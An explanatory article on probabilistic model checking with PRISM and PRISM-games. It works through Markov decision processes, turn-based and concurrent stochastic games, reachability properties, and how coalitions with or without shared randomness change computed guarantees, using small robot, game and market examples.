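# Probabilistic model checking with PRISM: verifying multi-agent strategies and reachability

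## Probabilistic models, reachability and the PRISM model checker

Model checking is a family of techniques for automatically deciding whether a mathematical model of a system satisfies a given property. The user specifies the system's possible states and the steps between them, and expresses the property in a formal logic. A program then checks the whole model and answers yes or no. Probabilistic model checking does this for models with random behaviour, such as a sensor that sometimes fails or a protocol that makes random choices. The answer is then often a number, such as the probability that the system ever fails or the average time it takes to finish. PRISM is one of the main probabilistic model checkers, and its extension PRISM-games covers models in which several agents make decisions.

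Any such answer is about the model. If a wheel slips one time in five in the model but one time in three in reality, the robot can be less reliable than the computed probability implies, even if the computation is correct. Both the computation and the model's fit to the system need checking, and PRISM helps directly only with the computation.

### PRISM and what people use it for

Development of PRISM began at the University of Birmingham in 1998, and the first public release came in 2001, according to *PRISM* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2024), the creators' talk for a test-of-time award the tool won in 2024. The team moved to Oxford in 2007, and Dave Parker now leads development there, according to PRISM's list of contributors. The current release, PRISM 4.11, came out on 9 October 2026 and is free and open source.

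The other widely used tool is Storm, whose version 1.13.0 appeared in May 2026. Storm accepts models written in PRISM's modelling language. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) describes that language as a de facto standard and lists PRISM, Storm and mcsta, from the Modest Toolset, as the most prominent checkers.

*Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) is the best guide to the method's range of use. It surveys roughly 400 application papers, sorted by field. The early work was on randomised distributed algorithms and communication protocols. Later papers cover airbag systems, pacemakers, cell signalling, satellite reliability, football tactics and exchanges between participants in US Supreme Court cases. The survey also describes a shift from checking finished designs towards using the tool to construct controllers. In one such project, mobile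 robots in offices and care homes ran the model checking repeatedly inside their control software. In another, an underwater vehicle's computed plans outperformed the existing hand-designed ones in a real-world trial. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker wrote PRISM and drew the papers from its bibliography, so the count is good evidence of breadth but little evidence of how often the method fails or does worse than something simpler.

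### States, chance and choice

A state is one complete assignment of values to the model's variables. A transition is a step to a next state drawn from a stated distribution. The simplest model built from these is a Markov chain, in which transitions are random and there are no choices to make. For each state *s*, the chain gives the probability P(*s*, *s′*) of moving next to each state *s′*, and these probabilities sum to 1. The probability of a finite path is the product of the transition probabilities along it. The probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state, so the state must include anything in the past that affects the future. For example, if a robot's second attempt is less reliable than its first, the model needs a variable that records the attempt number.

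A Markov decision process, or MDP, adds one decision-maker. In each state, the decision-maker picks from one or more actions, each with its own probability distribution over next states. The model assigns no probabilities to the decision-maker's choices, which makes MDPs useful for more than planning. *Probabilistic Model Checking*, an earlier introductory chapter by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, lists things a modeller can represent as open choices: the instructions a robot receives, the order in which parallel components run, and the moves of an unknown attacker.

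A strategy settles these choices by giving an action, or a distribution over actions, for every history of play. "Policy" and "scheduler" are common names for the same thing in the literature.

### A robot with two routes

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal and can try either of two routes. The short route gets it there with probability 0.8 and otherwise breaks it for good. The long route gets it there with probability 0.5, and otherwise the robot ends up back where it started and chooses again. In PRISM's language:

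```
mdp

module robot
  s : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 = choosing, 1 = at the goal, 2 = broken

  [short] s=0 -> 0.8 : (s'=1) + 0.2 : (s'=2);
  [long]  s=0 -> 0.5 : (s'=1) + 0.5 : (s'=0);
  []      s>0 -> true;
endmodule

label "goal"   = s=1;
label "broken" = s=2;

rewards "attempts"
  [short] true : 1;
  [long]  true : 1;
endrewards
```

The keyword at the top declares the model type. The module has one variable, `s`, with three possible values. Each line with an arrow is a command, which consists of an optional action name in square brackets, then a guard (the condition under which the command is available), then the possible outcomes with their probabilities. In the outcomes, `s'` means the new value of `s`. Two guards hold when `s=0`, which PRISM treats as a choice in an MDP. The last command keeps the robot where it is once it has arrived or broken. Labels name sets of states for use in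 properties.

Reachability is the event that play eventually, or within a stated number of steps, enters a set of target states. Here the target is the goal, and the first thing to compute is the highest probability of ever getting there. Call it *x*. Taking the short route gives 0.8. Taking the long route gives 0.5 immediately, plus a 0.5 chance of standing in the same place with the same prospects. So

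*x* = max(0.8, 0.5 + 0.5*x*),

and the only solution is *x* = 1. The strategy behind it is to take the long route every time. After *n* attempts the chance of still being at the start is 0.5 to the power *n*, which shrinks towards zero.

The lowest probability solves the same equation with min in place of max, and is 0.8. A robot gets this probability by taking the short route immediately. Taking the long route first can only raise it.

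A deadline changes which strategy is best. With two steps allowed, always taking the long route succeeds with probability only 0.75, while the short route still gives 0.8. Taking the long route first and then, if that fails, the short one is better than either, succeeding with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. This strategy can be found by working backwards from the deadline, using the best result with one step left to compute the best with two, and so on.

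| Steps left | Short route now | Long route now, then the best choice | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | short |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | long |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.95 | long |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.975 | long |

The robot's best move differs between the first row and the rest, even though it is in the same state in every row. An optimal strategy may therefore have to keep track of the time left when there is a deadline. Without a deadline, a fixed action for each state is enough to achieve the maximum probability. Kwiatkowska and colleagues' introductory chapter has a slightly larger example, a robot on a grid of six squares. The robot's best chance of reaching one kind of goal square is 0.8 within one step, 0.96 within two and 0.99 within three. In the three-step version, its best move from one square is east if it arrives there after one step and west if it arrives after two, because the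 eastern route takes too long with only one step left.

### Writing the question down

PRISM's notation for these questions centres on the P operator, which takes a description of a path and refers to the probability of following a path that fits it. The three computations above are

```
Pmax=? [ F "goal" ]       // 1
Pmin=? [ F "goal" ]       // 0.8
Pmax=? [ F<=2 "goal" ]    // 0.9
```

`F` means "eventually", and `F<=2` means "within two steps". For a Markov chain there is nothing to maximise over, so the query is `P=?`.

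The operator can also take a bound, as in `P>=0.8 [ F "goal" ]`, which makes the answer true or false. For a model with choices, PRISM's *The P operator* defines such a property as true only if the bound holds for all strategies. So `P>=0.8 [ F "goal" ]` is true of the robot and `P>=0.9 [ F "goal" ]` is false, even though some strategy reaches the goal with probability 1. To find out whether the robot *can* reach the goal with probability above 0.9, one needs the maximum probability instead.

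U means "until". The path description `a U b` fits a path if `b` eventually holds and `a` holds at every state before that, and `a U<=k b` also requires `b` to hold within *k* steps. F is the special case in which `a` is always true. The condition on `a` is useful when the route to the goal matters. For example, `!"hazard" U<=10 "goal"` covers only the paths that reach the goal within ten steps without entering a hazard first. The two-route robot example doesn't need this condition, because a broken robot never reaches the goal. G means "always" and is used for properties such as never entering a hazard.

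Rewards extend this from probabilities to averages. A reward is a number attached to a state or an action, and it can also measure something to be minimised, such as time, energy or lost messages. The robot model attaches 1 to each attempt. The R operator gives the expected total, so `Rmin=? [ F "goal" ]` is the smallest expected number of attempts needed to reach the goal. That number is 2, from always taking the long route (*n* = 1 + 0.5*n*). PRISM's *Reward-based properties* defines the expected reward as infinite whenever the probability of reaching the target is below 1. This rules out the short route, which ends after a single attempt but leaves a 0.2 chance of never arriving. If the target is changed to `"goal" | "broken"`, meaning either one, the short route becomes best and the minimum drops to 1, because breaking down now counts as finishing. Other forms add up the reward over a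 fixed number of steps (`C<=k`) or discount later rewards.

### Fixing a strategy

Once a strategy fixes every choice in an MDP, only the random outcomes remain, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain. Under "always short", the robot moves from the start to the goal with probability 0.8 and to the broken state with probability 0.2. Under "always long", it reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and returns to the start with probability 0.5. "Long first, then short" needs one more state, because the robot makes a different move from the start on its second attempt than on its first. In general, the chain's states must include the strategy's memory.

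The resulting chain can be used to check other properties of the same strategy. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, do this with a children's board game in which players try to pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. The best strategy wins with probability 0.63. Under that strategy, the players pick all the cherries before the raven arrives with probability 0.77, while a strategy chosen for the cherries alone achieves 0.91. A strategy that is optimal for one property may not be optimal for another, so each property has to be checked separately.

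### What an exhaustive computation adds to simulation

An alternative is to run the model many times and count the outcomes. This works well enough for a Markov chain. Ten thousand runs of the always-short robot will usually give an estimate within about 0.8 percentage points of the true 80%. The method works poorly for rare events, since ten thousand runs will most likely include no instance of a failure that happens once in a million runs.

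Choices cause a deeper problem for simulation, because simulating an MDP requires deciding how the decision-maker behaves. If the robot picks its route by a fair coin toss each time, the simulation will settle near 0.867, which is neither the best case nor the worst, and more runs will only make that estimate more precise. Model checking covers every strategy at once, and it also covers every starting point. PRISM's *Syntax And Semantics* explains that the tool usually has to compute a value for every state, though by default it reports only the one for the initial state.

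In *A Formal Analysis of Bluetooth Device Discovery*, Duflot, Kwiatkowska and colleagues used PRISM to compute the best-case and worst-case expected times for Bluetooth devices to find each other. A receiver may start listening at any moment in the sender's cycle, so the model has 17,179,869,184 possible initial states. Their analysis was exhaustive, whereas simulation would have needed extra probabilistic assumptions. Researchers have also used PRISM to find an error in an earlier pen-and-paper analysis of a scheme for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. The error overstated the reliability in some cases and understated it in others.

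An exhaustive check covers only one finite model at a time. In 2005 McIver and Morgan conjectured which starting configurations are the slowest for a self-stabilising network algorithm, and probabilistic model checking supported the conjecture on the cases tried. The general proof took more than ten further years, according to a survey by Kwiatkowska and colleagues. The computed values also have a small numerical error in most settings. A large advantage of simulation is that it never has to store the whole model. PRISM offers a simulation-based mode with statistical guarantees, and the survey recommends such methods mainly for models without choices and properties with a time limit.

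### Why models get large

Storage is a constraint because each added variable multiplies the number of states. The robot has three states. Adding a battery level from 0 to 10 gives 3 × 11 = 33 combinations. A model with two of the original robots has 9, because each state must record where both robots are. Ten robots give 59,049 and twenty give about 3.5 billion. The tool can ignore any combinations that are impossible to reach, but the number of states usually still grows exponentially with the number of components.

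The orchard game shows the same effect at a modest scale. A cut-down version with two kinds of fruit and two pieces of each has 90 states, and the full game with four kinds and four pieces of each has 22,469. Volk and colleagues had already kept the model small by leaving out the basket and the number of players, neither of which affects who wins. The modeller has to make such judgements, and checking the model cannot show whether an omitted variable mattered.

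A decision diagram is a data structure that stores regular models compactly by sharing repeated patterns. Storm can hold the orchard game's 44,954 transitions in a diagram with only 946 nodes. Compact storage also made it feasible to analyse the Bluetooth models, some of which have more than ten billion states, although the researchers still had to split the problem into 32 separate Markov chains, each with 536,870,912 initial states.

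## Describing several agents as a stochastic game

The robot with two routes was the only decision-maker in its model. If another robot or an attacker also makes choices, the model must specify who makes each choice and what each agent knows when choosing. A stochastic game is a model with chance and several decision-makers, called players. In a turn-based game, one player chooses in each state, while in a concurrent game the players choose at the same time without knowing each other's current choices. PRISM-games supported only turn-based games until version 3.0, which Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues describe in *PRISM-games 3.0*.

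### The definitions

A turn-based stochastic game, as Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche (2017) define it in *PRISM-games*, consists of:

- a finite set of players;
- a finite set of states, one of them the initial state, with each state belonging to exactly one player;
- a finite set of actions, at least one of which is available in each state;
- a transition function δ, where δ(*s*, *a*) is the probability distribution over next states when the player who owns state *s* takes action *a*.

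The player who owns the current state picks an available action, and the next state is then determined by chance. That state may belong to the same player again, so the turns need not alternate.

In a concurrent game, every player chooses an action in each state, so no single player owns the state. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) gives each player *i* a separate finite set of actions. In state *s*, each player picks one of their own available actions, or the idle action ⊥ if they have none. These choices form a joint action (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), and the transition function assigns it a distribution δ(*s*, (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ)) over next states. The modeller can therefore make the outcome depend on the combination of choices in any way. However, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players, much as the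 number of states does with the number of components.

A turn-based game is a concurrent game in which exactly one player can do anything other than idle in each state. If it is the same player in every state, the game is an MDP. The two-route robot is such a game with one player. Adding players who only ever had one action available would not change much, since the robot would still be the only one making decisions.

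### Rock-paper-scissors in the PRISM-games language

PRISM's site introduces the concurrent language with two players who play rock-paper-scissors over and over. Here is the model, with the scoring lines regrouped by result:

```
csg

player player1 m1 endplayer
player player2 m2 endplayer

module m1
  [r1] true -> true;   // play rock
  [p1] true -> true;   // play paper
  [s1] true -> true;   // play scissors
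endmodule

module m2 = m1 [r1=r2, p1=p2, s1=s2] endmodule

module recorder
  win : [-1..2];       // -1 = nothing played yet
  // draws
  [r1,r2] true -> (win'=0);
  [p1,p2] true -> (win'=0);
  [s1,s2] true -> (win'=0);
  // player 1 wins the round
  [r1,s2] true -> (win'=1);
  [p1,r2] true -> (win'=1);
  [s1,p2] true -> (win'=1);
  // player 2 wins the round
  [s1,r2] true -> (win'=2);
  [r1,p2] true -> (win'=2);
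  [p1,s2] true -> (win'=2);
endmodule
```

The keyword `csg` stands for concurrent stochastic game and replaces `mdp`. Each of the two player blocks lists a player's name followed by the modules that player controls, so `player1` makes the choices in `m1`.

Module `m1` has no variables. All three of its commands have the guard `true`, which makes rock, paper and scissors available in every state. The `true` after the arrow means the command changes nothing inside the module. A stricter guard would limit when a player can act. For example, in the site's other concurrent model, where two users share a radio channel, the guard `e1>0` lets a user transmit only while that user has energy left.

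The players need different action names, so player 1 has `r1` and player 2 has `r2`. PRISM modules usually move together when their commands share an action name, but in a concurrent game all the players move together at every step, and the distinct names identify which player took each action. The line defining `m2` copies `m1` with the names replaced. If `m1` had variables, the modeller would have to rename those as well.

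The `recorder` module stores the result in `win`. Each of its commands is labelled with a list of actions. For example, the command labelled `[r1,p2]` applies when player 1 plays rock and player 2 plays paper, and it sets `win` to 2. In the notation of the definition, δ(*s*, (r1, p2)) assigns probability 1 to the state with `win=2`. The order of actions in a list does not matter here, but in a module that belongs to a player, the first action must be that player's own. Because `win` is the only variable, the game has four states.

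No player controls `recorder`, so PRISM-games requires it to be deterministic. It is, because exactly one command matches each of the nine pairs of moves. If the modeller added a second command for `[r1,r2]` that counted double rock as a win for player 1, no player could choose between the two. The requirement still allows random outcomes. In the radio model, an uncontrolled module randomly draws whether a transmission gets through, with odds that depend on whether one user or both transmitted. The users' modules read the result within the same step, so one collision can spoil both messages.

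Uncontrolled modules are also useful for bookkeeping. An example on the site counts rounds with a module whose commands have empty action lists, `[]`, so they run regardless of what the players choose. Rewards can also use action lists. For example, the line `[r1,s2] true : 1` in player 1's reward structure gives one point for beating scissors with rock.

### The same game with turns

In a turn-based version the players move in separate steps, so the model needs a variable to hold player 1's move until player 2 has replied:

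```
smg

player player1 [r1], [p1], [s1] endplayer
player player2 [r2], [p2], [s2] endplayer

module game
  first : [0..3] init 0;    // 0 = player 1 to move
                            // 1, 2, 3 = rock, paper, scissors
  win   : [-1..2] init -1;

  [r1] first=0 -> (first'=1);
  [p1] first=0 -> (first'=2);
  [s1] first=0 -> (first'=3);

  [r2] first>0 -> (win'=(first=1)?0:((first=2)?1:2)) & (first'=0);
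  [p2] first>0 -> (win'=(first=2)?0:((first=3)?1:2)) & (first'=0);
  [s2] first>0 -> (win'=(first=3)?0:((first=1)?1:2)) & (first'=0);
endmodule
```

The keyword `smg`, for stochastic multi-player game, declares a turn-based model. The player blocks now list actions, and PRISM-games determines which player owns a state from the actions available there. The tool rejects a model if two players have actions in the same state, as Chen, Forejt and colleagues explain in *PRISM-games*, their paper on the tool's first version. The expression `x?y:z` means *y* if *x* holds and *z* otherwise, so the command for `r2` records a draw if player 1 chose rock, a win for player 1 if paper, and a win for player 2 if scissors.

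Player 2 now chooses after seeing `first`, so it can win every round by picking the move that beats it. The highest probability of ever winning a round that player 1 can guarantee is therefore 0, no matter how many rounds they play, compared with 1 in the concurrent version. Choosing at random does not help player 1 in the turn-based version, because player 2 sees the result of the draw before moving.

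Both files use the same scoring rules. The result changed because player 1's move became part of the state before player 2 chose, and a strategy can use the full history of play (the next section covers players who cannot see the whole state). Letting player 2 go first would reverse the result. If the model tossed a fair coin before every round to decide who goes second, each player could guarantee a one-half chance of winning the first round. All of these are valid turn-based games, and a modeller told only that "they play rock-paper-scissors" could write any of them.

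### When the order of moves matters

Modellers often make agents take turns for convenience. Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche's example has three robots on a grid of six squares, and a scheduling module makes them move one at a time so that the model is turn-based. One square holds only one robot, and a robot that tries to enter it while it is occupied stays where it is. If two robots try to enter the empty square, the first to move gets it. A concurrent model would need an explicit rule for two robots trying to enter at once.

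*Automated Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues) contains two security examples that could not be modelled properly if the players took turns. In one, a defender picks which detection library to run and an attacker picks an attack. Each library detects only some attacks, so an attacker who saw the defender's choice could pick an attack it misses. In the other, a radio user picks a channel and an attacker picks one to jam. An attacker who saw the user's choice first could jam that channel.

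A turn-based model can also make an attacker look weaker than it is. The same paper revisits a model in which a user buys services from three providers, and the providers tell each other when the user fails to pay. In the original turn-based version, the user had to either pay or fail to pay for one request before approaching another provider. The concurrent version allows several requests at once, so the user can obtain more unpaid services before the providers can warn each other.

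### The futures-market investors

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who moves second can always win. Moving second matters less in a futures-market example, and in some versions it makes no difference. The original game comes from McIver and Morgan, and PRISM's page on it gives the rules. At the start of any month, an investor can reserve a fixed number of shares, which arrive a month later at their value at that time. The opposing player is the market, which tries to keep the investor's return low. It can bar the investor from reserving, but never two months in a row and, in the versions below, not in the first month.

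The remaining changes are random. The share value moves on a scale from 0 to 10 and goes up with probability *p*/10 each month. The number *p* also changes, tending to rise when the shares are below 5 and fall when they are above 5. The share value has a cap, which starts at 10 and has a one-half chance of dropping by 1 each month. Waiting may therefore bring a better price, but the cap may fall in the meantime.

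In PRISM's turn-based file for one investor, each month has three stages: the investor decides, the market decides whether to bar the investor, and the prices change. The concurrent file has two stages, because the investor and the market decide at the same time. Kwiatkowska and colleagues found that this made no difference to the investor's best guaranteed profit. They explain that the market has the same information as the investor, so it can work out when investing is the best move without first seeing the investor's decision.

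They then added a second investor. If both investors cash in during the same month, their profits fall, so each has a reason to avoid the other. In the concurrent version, both investors and the market decide simultaneously. In the turn-based version, the investors decide one after the other, in an order the market picks, and the market then decides whom to bar. With profit equal to the share value apart from that penalty, the comparison came out as follows:

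| Whose profit | Who opposes it | Turn-based against concurrent |
|---|---|---|
| A single investor's | the market | no difference |
| The first investor's | the second investor and the market | 3.75 against about 4.33 over three months |
| The first investor's, with the second helping | the market | no difference |
| Both investors' combined | the market | higher in the concurrent game, given enough months |

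In the second row, the first investor's best plan in the turn-based game is to invest in the first month, when the market cannot bar anyone, for an expected profit of 3.75. In the concurrent game, the first investor earns about 15% more by being unpredictable, because the second investor can no longer be sure of investing at the same moment and reducing the profit. Under the best strategy, the first investor invests in the first month with probability of about 0.495. In the second month, the first investor invests for certain if the other has already cashed in, and otherwise with probability of about 0.96 if the shares have risen and 0.95 if they have fallen. The third month is the last chance, so the first investor then invests for certain.

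Combined profit rises for a related reason. The market can work out when it would be best for one of the investors to invest, but not which of them will, so it sometimes bars the wrong one. This uncertainty has no value when the second investor is helping the first, because the helper only has to avoid interfering, which it can do equally well in either version.

In their paper on version 3.0, Kwiatkowska and colleagues call the turn-based values artificially low and the concurrent ones correct. That is right if the decisions are simultaneous. In a market where the opponent sees orders before acting, the turn-based values would be the correct ones. The study compares two models of an invented market and has no real trading data to show which fits better.

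The 3.75 is still a valid guarantee, because a strategy that secures it against opponents who see the investor's move also secures it against opponents who don't. If two encodings offer the same actions and differ only in who sees what, letting the opponents move last gives a cautious answer, and letting them move first gives an optimistic one. The true simultaneous value lies between the two. For player 1's chance of ever winning at rock-paper-scissors, those limits are 0 and 1, so the cautious answer is safe but useless. These bounds may fail if the encodings offer different actions. With the unpaid services, the turn-based model gave the user fewer options, and its answer was too favourable to the providers.

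### What every encoding commits the modeller to

A modeller has to fix several things before PRISM-games can compute anything, including the order of moves, a finite list of actions and a finite range for each variable. In the intrusion model, a detection policy that limits the damage does so against every sequence of attacks from the modeller's list, but the result does not cover attacks missing from that list. In the investor model, shares cannot rise above 10, however well the company does.

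Time passes in discrete steps, and the modeller decides what a step is. In the first version of the concurrent language, one player's update could not depend on another player's choice. The early rock-paper-scissors model therefore stored both moves in variables and used an extra "restart" move to begin the next round. It had ten reachable states instead of four, and each round took two steps. A property about the first ten steps covered five rounds in that model, but covers ten in the current one. Larger models also had extra intermediate states. The intrusion model with 200 rounds had 4,781 states in the earlier paper and 600 in the 2020 one, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues attribute such reductions mainly to removing intermediate states.

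PRISM-games also supports timed games, which are turn-based and have real-valued clocks. They model systems that depend on real time, such as a protocol that aborts if no acknowledgement arrives soon enough. The tool translates timed games into turn-based games with discrete steps before solving them.

The modeller must also specify every probability, and the tool treats these values as exact. A modeller who is unsure of a probability can leave it as an undefined constant and run the check for a range of values. The radio model does this for the probability that a transmission succeeds.

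Finally, the modeller decides which parts of the system are players and which are chance. PRISM's page on the investor compares these options for a single investor with no limit on the number of months and shares that start at 5. If the market chooses when to bar the investor so as to do the most harm, the best expected sale price is 5.52. If a fair coin toss decides whether the market bars each time it is allowed to, the price rises to 5.70. If the market never bars, the price is 5.80. A market that bars at every opportunity gives 5.64, which is still higher than 5.52 because the harmful market saves its bars for the months when they do the most damage.

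## Strategies, coalitions and what players are assumed to share

A game model fixes the players and their moves, but the computed probabilities also depend on what players know when they move and what coalition members can do together. PRISM-games assumes that every player sees the whole state and that coalition members can make random choices together in secret. Either assumption can greatly change the result. In one example below, the probability is 1/3 or 1 depending on the assumption.

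### Kinds of strategy

For concurrent games, Kwiatkowska and colleagues write a strategy for player *i* as a function

σᵢ : histories → distributions over player *i*'s available actions,

where a history is the sequence of states and joint actions so far.

A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state, not on earlier play. A deterministic strategy picks a single action with certainty. For the two-route robot, "always long" is both memoryless and deterministic, while "long first, then short" is deterministic but needs memory. Playing rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each is memoryless but randomised.

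The kind of strategy a player needs depends on the model and the goal:

| Model and goal | Needs randomisation? | Needs memory? |
|---|---|---|
| MDP or turn-based game, reach the target eventually | no | no |
| MDP or turn-based game, reach it within *k* steps | no | yes, the steps left |
| Concurrent game, reach the target eventually | yes | no |
| Concurrent game, reach it within *k* steps | yes | yes, the steps left |

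Concurrent games need randomisation because an opponent can exploit a predictable player. The third row needs qualifying because in some concurrent games no strategy attains the best probability exactly, although memoryless strategies can get arbitrarily close to it.

Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* that PRISM-games constructs strategies that follow this pattern. With a step limit, a strategy has a separate distribution over actions for each state and time step. One of their examples is slotted ALOHA, a protocol in which several users send packets over one channel. A user with a deadline faces two others who are trying to cause collisions, so the user starts by randomising when to send. Once the others have sent their packets, or the deadline is close, the user stops randomising and sends.

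### The value of a game

Suppose player 1 wants to reach a target and player 2 wants to prevent it. Player 1 picks a strategy σ₁, and player 2, knowing σ₁, picks the most damaging reply σ₂. The best that player 1 can ensure is the max-min:

max over σ₁ of (min over σ₂ of the probability of reaching the target).

If player 2 has to reveal a strategy first, the order of max and min swaps, giving the min-max. (Strictly, these are a supremum and an infimum, because the best result may be one that players can approach but not reach.) The max-min never exceeds the min-max, because knowing the opponent's strategy cannot make a player's result worse. A game is determined if the two are equal, and their common value is the value of the game.

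One round of rock-paper-scissors shows why randomisation matters. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If both players must use deterministic strategies, whoever reveals a strategy first loses, so the max-min is −1 and the min-max is 1. Suppose instead that player 1 chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃. Player 1's expected score is then *x*₂ − *x*₃ against rock, *x*₃ − *x*₁ against paper and *x*₁ − *x*₂ against scissors. These scores add up to 0, so the smallest cannot be above 0, and all three are 0 when each probability is 1/3. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 in the same way, so the value of the game is 0.

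Revealing a strategy is different from revealing a move. Here player 2 learns that player 1 will play rock with probability 1/3, but not whether player 1 will play it this time. In the turn-based version, player 2 saw the move itself.

Two-player concurrent games with finitely many states are determined for all the zero-sum objectives that Kwiatkowska and colleagues consider. A single value therefore gives both how much one side can ensure and how low the other side can keep that amount.

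### Turning a coalition into one player

When there are more than two players, PRISM-games first reduces the game to two. Kwiatkowska and colleagues call the result the coalition game, and the construction goes as follows:

1. Split the players into a coalition *C* and everyone else.
2. Replace *C* with a single player, whose actions are combinations of one available action for each member (or the idle action for a member who has none).
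3. Replace everyone else with a second player in the same way.
4. Keep the states, transition probabilities and rewards as they were.

Two robots that can each go left (L) or right (R) become one player with four actions: (L,L), (L,R), (R,L) and (R,R). A strategy for this player can use any probability distribution over the four actions, including one that assigns 1/2 to (L,L) and 1/2 to (R,R).

Robots that randomise separately cannot do this. If the first goes left with probability *p* and the second with *q*, they play (L,R) with probability *p*(1−*q*) and (R,L) with probability (1−*p*)*q*. They are certain to agree only if both of these are 0, which requires *p* and *q* to be both 0 or both 1, so that neither robot randomises.

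The construction therefore assumes that the coalition's members share a source of randomness, and that their opponents do not see the result before moving. This assumes more than the ability to agree on a plan beforehand, which independent players also have.

Merging the opponents does not have this drawback. Once the coalition has fixed its strategy, the opponents face an MDP, where they can do as well with a deterministic strategy as with a randomised one. They can carry out a deterministic strategy together without a coin. The assumption is also harmless in turn-based games, where only one player moves at a time and nobody needs to randomise. The logic rPATL, in which PRISM-games users write their properties, originally covered only turn-based games, so the issue arose when it was extended to concurrent ones.

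The assumption that coalition members share randomness is easy to overlook. Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* that the definitions of two earlier logics for concurrent games, PATL and PAMC, do not include shared randomness, although the proofs about those logics rely on it. Kwiatkowska and colleagues do state the assumption, since they define what a coalition can ensure in terms of the coalition game, but a user who reads only the computed number could miss it. For example, PRISM-games computed the combined profit of the two futures-market investors by treating them as a single player, who can secretly choose at random which of them invests. Investors without a private way to coordinate might not be able to guarantee as much profit.

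### Two robots and a sliding door

Brice and colleagues use a small example to show how much the assumption can matter. Two robots are trying to move an object past a sliding door. In each round, each robot pushes left or right while an opponent opens the left or right side, and all three choose at once. If the robots push the same way and that side is open, the object gets through. If that side is closed, nothing happens and they try again. If the robots push in different directions, the object breaks.

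With a shared secret coin, the robots both push left on heads and both right on tails. They never break the object, and in every round they get it through with probability 1/2, whatever the opponent does, so they eventually succeed with probability 1.

Now suppose the robots randomise separately, pushing left with probabilities *p* and *q*. If the opponent always opens the left side, the robots succeed in a given round with probability *pq* and try again with probability (1−*p*)(1−*q*). Their probability *x* of eventually succeeding satisfies

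*x* = *pq* + (1−*p*)(1−*q*)*x*, so *x* = *pq* / (1 − (1−*p*)(1−*q*)).

If the opponent always opens the right side, the same argument gives (1−*p*)(1−*q*) / (1 − *pq*). With *p* = *q* = 1/2, both formulas give (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. At these values, the opponent cannot do better by switching sides, because each round has a 1/4 chance of success, a 1/4 chance of a retry and a 1/2 chance of breakage whichever side is open.

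No other choice of *p* and *q* ensures more. Write *a* = *pq* for the chance that both push left, *b* = (1−*p*)(1−*q*) for the chance that both push right, and *c* = *p*(1−*q*) + (1−*p*)*q* for the chance of breakage. The sum of two non-negative numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so

*c* ≥ 2√(*p*(1−*q*)(1−*p*)*q*) = 2√(*ab*),

which is at least twice the smaller of *a* and *b*. The opponent can keep opening the side that the robots are less likely to choose together. Breakage is then at least twice as likely as success in every round, so the robots succeed with probability at most 1/3.

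This argument covers robots that use the same *p* and *q* in every round. It extends to all strategies because, by a theorem in the same paper, a team that can ensure more than a given probability of reaching a target can do so with memoryless strategies.

Keeping the coin secret from the opponent matters as much as sharing it among the robots. If the opponent could see it before choosing a side, robots that followed it would find the door closed every time.

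The order in which the two sides reveal their strategies now matters too. If the opponent had to reveal its strategy first, the robots could both push towards whichever side was more likely to be open, and would eventually succeed with probability 1. For independent robots the max-min is therefore 1/3 and the min-max is 1, so the game is not determined. The min-max is the same with a shared coin, because a team that already knows its opponent's strategy does not need to randomise. The coalition game is determined, so its value equals that min-max. The highest probability that a coalition can ensure, as computed by PRISM-games, is therefore an upper bound on what independent members can ensure, and it can be far above what they can actually achieve.

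### Solving games without a shared coin

Private randomness also makes the games harder to solve. If a team shares a coin, deciding whether it can win almost surely (with probability 1 under a single strategy) takes polynomial time. Brice and colleagues prove that without a shared coin, the problem is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method for it is known.

The proof turns the problem of finding a clique in a graph into a game. A clique of size *k* is a set of *k* points with an edge between every two of them. Two teammates each name a slot number from 1 to *k* and a point in the graph, while the opponent names a slot number for each teammate. If either teammate's slot number differs from the one the opponent named for them, the players repeat the round. If both match, the teammates must have named the same point for the same slot, or two points joined by an edge for different slots. Otherwise,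 they lose the game.

If the graph has a clique of size *k*, the teammates can memorise it, choose slots at random and win with probability 1. Otherwise, they cannot guarantee a winning probability above 3/4. Deciding whether the team can win with probability 1 therefore means deciding whether the clique exists. If the teammates shared a coin, they could draw their slots and points together and win on any graph with at least one edge.

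For thresholds below 1, Brice and colleagues show that the problem is also NP-hard. They give a method that expresses the whole game as a system of polynomial inequalities, but in their tests it failed to find a value for any game with private randomness within ten minutes. A second method took between 0.2 and 10 seconds per game. It improves a lower bound step by step, but it may underestimate the answer because its numerical optimiser can return a solution that is only locally best. PRISM-games took between 1.3 and 7.3 seconds on the same games with shared randomness, so only the second method is comparable in speed.

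In the pursuit games, agents try to meet at a vertex of a graph before a pursuer catches any of them. Some of the resulting values are below.

| Game | Private randomness | Shared randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, two agents, 27 states | 0.290 | 0.500 |
| Pursuit, two agents, 64 states | 0.296 | 0.999 |
| Pursuit, three agents, 256 states | at least 0.075 | 0.750 |
| Robots on a windy grid, 16 states | 0.293 | 0.324 |
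| Two radio sensors and a jammer, 5 states | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The gap between strategies with and without a shared coin is large in the pursuit games, where agents have to be unpredictable and still end up in the same place. It disappears in the radio game, where two sensors with one packet each share two channels and lose if they collide or if the opponent jams a channel in use. If both send at once on different channels, the jammer can always hit one of them, so they do best by taking turns. Each then picks a channel at random and gets through with probability 1/2, so both get through with probability 1/4. A shared coin doesn't help because only one sensor randomises at a time.

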